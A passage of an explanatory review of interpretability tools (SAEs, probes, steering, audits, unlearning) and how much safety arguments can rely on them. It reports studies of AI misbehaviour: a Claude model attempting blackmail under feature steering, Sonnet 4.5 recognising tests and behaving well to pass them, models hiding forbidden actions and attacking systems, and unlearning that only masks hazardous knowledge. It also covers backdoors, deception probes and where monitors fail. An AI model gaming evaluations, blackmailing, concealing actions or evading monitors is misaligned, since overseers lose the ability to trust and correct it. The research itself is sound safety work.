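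The penalty on active entries rewards this. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The activation for "short" is $s + w$, since the word never occurs without its first letter. The SAE has two ways to reproduce it exactly:

| | Active features | Sum of their strengths |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for $s$ and one for $w$ | 2 | 2 |
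| One feature for $s + w$ | 1 | 1.41 |

The second way gives a lower training loss. The encoder for the general feature can implement it by taking the dot product with $s - w$, which gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". The label "starts with S" then looks right on almost every example a researcher is likely to check.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by others, and changing the SAE's size or its number of active features didn't eliminate it. Absorption could also affect a general deception feature if the SAE had a separate feature for one kind of lie. A monitor that used only the general feature would then miss that kind of lie every time.

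### Lists from random networks

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, explanations of the SAE features scored about as well as explanations of features from trained models. As a control, they replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

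A random network still gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can recover a feature that is correctly explained as "the word *serendipitous*." Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract properties. The average score doesn't capture this difference.

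Stability across training runs is a better test of features than explanation scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred from run to run, although their explanations could still score highly.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed its encoder or its decoder at random values, or limited how far each decoder direction could move from its random start. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a model's answers. However, an SAE with the third restriction can still learn a lot. Its decoder directions could move until their cosine similarity to their starting points fell to 0.8, which allows a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. Unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically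 overlap by only about 0.02.

A fairer comparison is with the neurons of an MLP layer, which are available without training a second network. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compares these neurons with SAE features and with transcoders. A transcoder is trained like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it approximates the layer's computation instead of only describing the result. The first column below measures how well a classifier that uses a few features can detect properties such as sentiment in new text, and the second measures the quality of the explanations. All results are for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

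| | Sparse probing | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.854 | 0.790 |
| SAE features | 0.846 | 0.782 |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.710 |
| Neurons, keeping the ten most active | 0.768 | 0.772 |
| Neurons in a random network | 0.798 | 0.679 |

On sparse probing, the SAE scores 0.048 higher than the random network, and ordinary neurons score 0.029 higher. The reported uncertainty on the SAE's score is ±0.161, which is too large to rank the three from these results. On explanations, the SAE has a clearer lead over ordinary neurons, but most of it disappears when one keeps only the ten most active neurons.

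The lists have little in common. Of the transcoder's 16,384 features, 3.2% had a close counterpart among the layer's neurons (a cosine similarity above 0.9), and 66% had a similarity below 0.3 with every neuron. The paper leaves open whether the transcoder split the neurons into simpler parts or invented features that the layer doesn't have. A third possibility is that some features are combinations of many neurons. A feature that combines 16 perpendicular neuron vectors in equal parts has a similarity of only 0.25 with each, so it would count as having no counterpart even though it consisted entirely of neurons. Since MLP layers normally combine many neurons, and small circuits of neurons can explain some tasks, the low overlap doesn't by itself show that the features are artificial.

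### Detecting harmful requests

An imperfect list of features might still be useful. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safety training), and tested the probes on new datasets with different jailbreaks. The researchers expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

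The ordinary probe did better, separating harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999 out of 1 on the new data. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap. The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

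Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied to the post, arguing that this wasn't a fair test of whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. Marks's reason was that even a perfect list of features might not help a probe generalise, because "harmful intent" as labelled in the datasets may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. Marks proposed that a better test would let a person read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones.

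That is a reasonable objection to the probes with few features, but it doesn't apply to another probe the team trained. This was an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with every feature available. On the new data, it scored up to 0.048 lower than the probe on the original activations. The SAE had therefore dropped some information about harmful intent, however the concept is divided up.

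SAEs did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best distinguished the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) also found SAEs useful for spotting such accidental patterns, but got similar results with simpler methods. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

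### Two features for green

A feature can have an accurate name and still have no effect on the behaviour its name suggests. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active when Claude is asked what colour grass is. Both respond to text about green and promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other leaves the answer unchanged.

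The two features differ in which later features they affect. The effective one is connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other is connected to features for the colour codes used in web design. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed its answer from that code to the code for blue.

To see how often such connections help, the researchers made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. A language model then ranked the features in each group. The score is 0 if the model always ranks the right feature first and would average 0.5 if the model guessed at random.

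| What the language model saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate each feature | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same, plus the later features it affects | 0.355 |

Given the evidence that researchers normally use to name features, the model did little better than guessing. The groups were deliberately hard, so this doesn't mean that most names are useless. But the result matters for safety work, where several features may seem to be about the same worrying thing. In a set of features related to desperation, strengthening one led Claude Haiku 4.5 to attempt blackmail in a test scenario, while strengthening any of the others did not. A descriptive claim about these features, however well supported, would not have identified the one that led to blackmail.

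### Attribution graphs

Connections between features are also the basis of attribution graphs, which show how a model gets from a prompt to its answer. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for all the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to several later ones. For a given prompt, the graph has a node for each active feature and a line for each effect of one feature on another. The researchers then remove the weaker nodes and lines and group similar features by hand.

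The graph stays close to the original model because it takes the attention weights from the real run and includes error nodes for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. But it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, and the error nodes record what the transcoder missed without explaining it.

Because the graph describes a replacement for the model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows the expected intermediate step, Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This result supports the Texas step but doesn't confirm every connection in the graph. The researchers warn that some of the indirect routes may not exist in the original model.

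They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they had found only a small part of the mechanism. The estimate is their own rough judgement. The published examples are the successes, so the method would look considerably weaker across the full set of prompts.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

The best argument for SAEs and transcoders is that they can find features nobody expected, whereas a probe can find only what somebody has already thought of. Training a probe for harmful intent, for example, requires having that concept and labelled examples of it, while training an SAE requires neither.

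Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to write a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the second ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit". In one version of the experiment, they steered at each position in turn, and only steering at the line break affected the final word.

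Using a feature as a lead like this requires only the descriptive claim that it picks out some pattern in the texts at hand. If the pattern turns out to be meaningless, the researcher has lost some time. The conclusion that Claude plans its rhymes requires a causal claim, which is supported by interventions on the real model, not by the SAE. Showing that Claude does this in general would require more poems, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of those they examined. None of this requires the list of features to be unique or complete. If another run would produce different features, that is a reason to try several runs.

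Under this defence, researchers can't check a model by going through a list of features, since failing to find a feature would prove very little. Marks accepts this, and describes SAEs as a fancy kind of clustering that is loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. But a method for finding leads should also be compared with other ways of finding them. Lindsey and colleagues say that many of their results surprised them, though they didn't write down their expectations beforehand. In an auditing game that Marks helped run, where the task was to work out what was wrong with a model, searching the training data by meaning proved to be a good alternative to SAEs.

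## How much weight safety arguments can rest on these accounts

A simplified account needs to be correct when people rely on it to decide whether to release a model or let it work unsupervised. Errors matter less when they use it only to suggest experiments.

Imagine a developer who has found a direction that seems to track deception, and who argues that a new model is honest because its reading along that direction stays low. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

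1. The label is right on the inputs that the developer tested.
2. It stays right on the inputs that the model will receive in deployment.
3. Nothing else in the model does the same job, so the model can't deceive anyone while the reading is low.
4. Further training does not change any of this.

If all four are true, the model lacks the dangerous property. A high reading supports the opposite conclusion, that the model will deceive people. This conclusion requires evidence that the component causes deception at ordinary strengths, but other components that do the same job needn't be ruled out, because one route to deception is enough. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature related to desperation, a Claude model attempted blackmail, which shows that the model can do this but not how often it will when the feature is at ordinary strengths.

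Most uses of an account need only some of the premises. In rising order of demand, they are:

| Use | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Raising an alarm | On the inputs the developer monitors, the label is right often enough to make the alarms worth checking |
| Steering | Changing the component has the intended effect on those inputs, with tolerable side effects |
| Auditing | The account leads to real problems, and if the auditor finds none, the search would probably have found any that exist |
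| Removing knowledge | No other part of the model can supply the knowledge, and further training doesn't bring it back |
| Certifying absence | All four premises, for every input the model could receive |

### Raising an alarm

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters wrote the arguments, which were about factual questions with plausible wrong answers. On the smallest models, the probes did no better than guessing. They were right 70% to 80% of the time on models with more than seven billion parameters, and over 90% of the time on versions trained for reasoning.

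Whether 90% is good enough depends on how rare deception is. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 90% of the deceptive replies but also flags 10% of the honest ones. Out of a million replies, it raises 900 correct alarms and 99,900 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. If it flagged only 0.1% of honest replies, there would be 999 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be correct. The first monitor is still useful because a slower, more expensive check could be run on only the flagged replies, about a tenth of the total, and still cover 90% of the deceptive ones.

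These figures assume that the probe works as well on deployed traffic as it did in testing, but deception probes often don't. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Three of the five probes reached 1.000 on data like the training data, but the best probe on two other datasets combined reached only 0.722.

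The best probe scored 0.992 on one dataset, but none scored above 0.706 on the other, in which the model plays a role. In the training data, each honest reply is identical to a deceptive one, and only the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) makes one of them a lie. The first dataset works the same way. In the role-playing dataset, the deception is in what the model writes. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise prompts that make a reply dishonest, rather than dishonest replies. Model size could also explain part of the gap, since another group's probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on the role-playing data.

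"Deception" is a broad label. The test sets in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) include a model that follows instructions to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. Another has learned the user's gender but has instructions to keep it secret, so it denies knowing. A third gives answers about biosecurity or cybersecurity that contradict what it has shown it believes. The models lie about different things and for different reasons, so one direction may not represent every kind of deception.

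A probe needs labelled examples, which don't exist for a kind of misuse that a developer has only just heard about. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could detect harmful text without any training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automatically generated descriptions of them, and a readout of what they add to the residual stream. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a trained classifier is probably the better choice when those examples are available.

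Harmful text is also easier to detect than deception. The harm is usually visible in the words, and Smith and colleagues' ordinary probe for harmful requests scored 0.999 on new data. Whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the model believes, which a monitor can't determine from the words alone.

### Steering

When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts describing a test with those on prompts describing a conversation with a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic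 Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind.

The researchers wanted to know whether the 0% was misleading. A single vector that made the model somewhat less aware of being tested was enough to answer that, so the account behind the vector didn't have to be complete. If something else in the model also recognises tests, the steered model may still have behaved better than it would have with real users.

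The 8% is harder to interpret as an estimate of how the model behaves in deployment. It could be too low, because the vector only partly removed the awareness, or too high, if the vector also disturbed something that normally restrains the model's behaviour. If the rate had stayed at 0% after steering, the researchers couldn't have concluded that the model was aligned, because they might have had the wrong vector.

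In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a more mundane problem. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct control of a web browser and a list of the actions available on each page. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were invented ones that weren't on the list, such as typing into a search box that the page didn't have. Steering along the direction of a linear probe corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but also turned 7% of the valid actions into invented ones.

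For this model, that is a good trade. In every 1,000 actions, steering would correct about 277 errors and cause about 47. But if a better model invented only 5% of its actions and steering worked equally well on it, steering would correct about 43 errors and cause about 67. The break-even point is where

$$0.85\,p = 0.07\,(1 - p)$$

or an error rate $p$ of about 7.6%. The behaviour that safety researchers worry about most is usually far rarer than that. A developer who wants to steer against it needs a vector with much smaller side effects, or an alarm good enough to determine when to apply the vector.

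The vector also lost much of its effect when Aghzal and colleagues rewrote the list of actions as a numbered list instead of JSON, a common data format. The direction had evidently captured something about the format as well as the tendency to invent actions. In Braun's results, steering vectors backfired on about a third of questions, which is another reason to measure the effect on the inputs one cares about.

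Steering doesn't require knowing which parts of the model produce a behaviour, and Aghzal and colleagues did not identify those parts for the invented actions they studied. The best intervention on specific attention heads and MLP layers corrected only 8.9% of these actions. Shone and Dunlap find that steering vectors taken from neurons work about as well as vectors from trained methods.

### Auditing

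An auditor checks a model for problems that its developer may not have thought of. A positive finding doesn't depend much on the account that led to it, because the auditor can test it directly. If a neuron's description suggests that a model behaves strangely when someone mentions a certain company, the auditor can mention the company and observe how the model responds.

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons this way in model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. Some had a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Others had emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. A third group got its flaw through subliminal learning, where a model picks up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in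 the original model helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

The study also gives some support to the premise about further training. Fine-tuning mostly seemed to reuse functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining, so a description of what a neuron writes may remain accurate afterwards. A description of when the neuron is active is less likely to stay accurate, because fine-tuning can produce new behaviour by activating old neurons in new situations.

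The comparison works only if the auditor has a version of the model without the flaw. If the flaw arose in pretraining, it will be in both versions, and comparing them won't reveal it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool, which translates activations into sentences. Two copies of a model are trained together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. When Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases in which the model internally treated the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. On a benchmark where AI agents must find what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it, and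 could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

The training requires only that the descriptions let the second copy rebuild the activation, not that they be true. A false sentence could do that if both copies had learned to use it in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions become more informative as training goes on, but still checked their audit findings with independent methods. That is the right way to use such a tool, and when it is used this way, the case for each finding rests mostly on the checks.

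Auditors also investigate misbehaviour after the fact. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. People will respond very differently depending on whether the model did it on purpose or was confused. In such cases, the account only has to be right about one event, so a researcher can test it in detail against that event without showing that it holds elsewhere.

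A clean audit is much harder to interpret than a positive finding. Let $q$ be the probability that a model has a hidden flaw before the audit, and $d$ the probability that the audit finds such a flaw if it exists. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the flaw exists falls to

$$\frac{q\,(1 - d)}{q\,(1 - d) + (1 - q)}$$

With $q = 0.10$, an audit that finds 80% of such flaws lowers the probability to about 2%, whereas one that finds 30% lowers it only to about 7%. Researchers can measure $d$ for flaws they planted, but nobody knows $d$ for a flaw that arose by accident in ordinary training, and planted flaws may well be easier to find.

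### Removing knowledge

Developers would like to delete dangerous knowledge from models, such as how to attack computer systems, before anyone can use it. In the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov takes the optimistic view that interventions on targeted neurons can precisely remove sensitive information and harmful behaviours. Belinkov also argues that researchers must automate these techniques for them to work beyond simple tasks.

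Removing knowledge from a model requires that no usable form of it survive anywhere, so finding one component that matters for the answer isn't enough. Shone and Dunlap tested this on 23 models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes how they reached this conclusion.

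The researchers tested unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. In the usual test, where the model has to answer A, B, C or D, some of them got close to 25% right, about what guessing would give. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. On this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

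A model could rank some right answers first by luck, or because the wrong ones sound implausible, so this test alone doesn't show that all the facts survived. Experiments that restored neurons to their state before unlearning make the conclusion more convincing. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, restoring a few dozen put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. Those few dozen are unlikely to have stored all those answers, especially since Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of the knowledge was probably in the parts of the model that the researchers did not restore. Restoring neurons requires the original model, so it can diagnose failed unlearning but isn't a new way to obtain the knowledge.

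Unlearning seems to hide knowledge in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity works like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the rest of the computation. The methods that looked most successful in the usual test had this effect. With four other methods, the model seems to reach the answer about halfway through its layers and then suppress it just before the output. Training had made certain neurons 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger with one method. These neurons are active on all kinds of text.

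Unlearning also shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in a consistent direction. For two unlearning methods, removing only this shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This one direction was therefore enough to hide much of the knowledge, but the researchers could learn almost nothing from it about where the knowledge was.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested whether facts removed from a model by unlearning stay removed. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning hadn't supplied those other facts, so the models must still have had them.

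A block on dangerous answers is still worth having, particularly when the developer runs the model and users can only send it text. It offers much less protection once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. The test also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone from the nine models that did not rank most of the right answers first. It might have failed to detect the knowledge, much as an edited model can give a new answer while the old fact remains intact elsewhere in the model.

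### Certifying absence

The claim that a model has no capacity or tendency to deceive covers every input and every part of the model, so one exception makes it false. Even an accurate partial account can miss exceptions in the parts of the model it doesn't describe, or on inputs where nobody has tested the account.

The parts an account leaves out matter because models often have several ways to do the same thing. After training a deception probe, Boxo and colleagues removed its direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. They could repeat this about 20 times in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 times in larger models, before no information was left for a probe to use. These counts probably overstate the number of separate signals, since an imperfect probe leaves some of its signal behind for the next one. Even so, the absence of a signal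 along any one of these directions is poor evidence that the model isn't being deceptive.

The web agent also had an alternative source of information. When Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the list of available actions, the agent's choice changed only if the list was its sole source. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, and it took the element from its own history instead. An auditor who scrambled the list in those steps could find no effect and wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use lists of actions. Backup heads are another example of an alternative source, since they begin to copy a name when the usual heads are missing.

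A complete account would close these gaps, but it would be enormous. inneratom-ai counted about 286,000 neurons per token for the largest Gemma 3 model, and even that count excludes weaker activations that could matter on unusual text.

Testing more inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a researcher tests an account on $n$ inputs and it never fails. The largest failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

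$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test on 10,000 inputs finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%. For a model that handles 100 million requests a day, that is up to 30,000 failures daily. This estimate assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the ones the model will receive. If they aren't, the rate could be higher.

The collections of text that researchers use to label neurons rarely include the unfamiliar situations in which models might behave dangerously. This is testingthewaters's main objection to the recent optimism about neurons, because people want interpretability to deal with the unexpected things models do in those situations.

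In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further and argue that no short account could include the dangerous cases. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they reason that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could have built a far smaller model. Much of a large model's complexity deals with situations that no simple rule handles correctly, and a short account has to leave those out.

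Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strong against short accounts of a whole model but weaker against short accounts of its parts. Copy suppression can be stated in one sentence and explains most of one GPT-2 head's direct effect on ordinary text, though nobody expects that sentence to explain the whole model. Their argument is strongest against using short accounts to certify that something is absent from a model, because that guarantee has to cover the whole model, including the exceptions. Friedman and colleagues provide a small-scale example of this problem, in which simplified models matched the originals on familiar inputs but failed on deeper nesting.

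Some claims of absence are certain because they follow from the design of transformers. For instance, the vector at one token can't contain information about later tokens, because attention only moves information forward. This follows from the algebra and holds for every input, but it is equally true of honest and dishonest models. Those models differ in their trained weights, and evidence about what those weights do always comes from a sample.

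A researcher can still make a limited claim, such as that a certain monitor would have caught at least 95% of the planted lies in a given set of conversations. Combined with behavioural tests and restrictions on what the model can do, this claim may be a good reason to deploy the model for a particular job, but it still doesn't prove that the model is honest.

### How much researchers expect from the field

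Researchers who accept most of this evidence still disagree about whether to aim for a complete understanding of models. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the comparison supports their view instead, because an MRI scan shows which regions of the brain are active but can't trace a thought from one neuron to the next.

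Representation engineering starts with patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking each molecule. It includes steering with directions, so the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this approach at least as much as it supports the study of circuits. But the approach also relies on the direction account, so it has the same problems with curved features, side effects and sensitivity to the prompt.

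Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's record, citing among other disappointments the BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset and a 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. After months of work, the DeepMind team found a group of components involved in one task, but the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

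That was in May 2025, before the audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and it was already disputed. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists improvements that came out of interpretability, such as a 2013 image classifier that was the best of its time and newer alternatives to transformers that researchers designed after learning about induction heads. These benefits are real, but they made models more capable and don't show that interpretability can support a safety argument.

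Cammarata is the most hopeful of the researchers discussed here. If a network's own neurons are legible, researchers can study the network directly, without first training a second network to approximate it. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and expects AI agents to test explanations on a scale that people couldn't manage. Using agents would partly answer the complaint that a full account would be too long, because nobody would have to read it all. But a safety argument based on such an account would also have to assume that the agents wrote and checked it correctly.

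Nanda has moved in the other direction. His team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction error, without learning much about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more from practical tests. Sparse autoencoders worked well for generating hypotheses about a model, but did worse than probes and steering vectors when the researchers already knew which concept to look for. Nanda says that in the Sonnet case, the work aimed at near-complete understanding contributed nothing, while a simple subtraction worked. The team now judges its methods by their results on a concrete task that stands in for a real safety goal. For more open-ended projects, it aims to stop after about two weeks and look for such a task.

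Nanda's team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed given enough time. One commenter on the team's post objected that this way of choosing projects will rarely lead to major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could reduce the risks from AI substantially. The disagreement is partly about what safety requires. Partial accounts can contribute a lot if monitoring and auditing are enough, but they can't certify that a very capable model has no dangerous goals. Giving up on complete understanding therefore means giving up on that certification, at least by this route.

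Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult. Over the past year it has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

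Tools that translate activations into text have been more successful than the attempt at a complete account, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An unreliable monitor can still be useful as a second check. If a check on the model's written reasoning misses 10% of bad actions and an internal monitor misses half, the two together miss 5%, provided their failures are unrelated. If the internal monitor catches only actions that the other check would have caught, they still miss 10%. To know which case is closer to the truth, developers would have to measure how often both miss the same real misbehaviour, which is rare and hard to label. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers don't yet understand their limits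 well, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.
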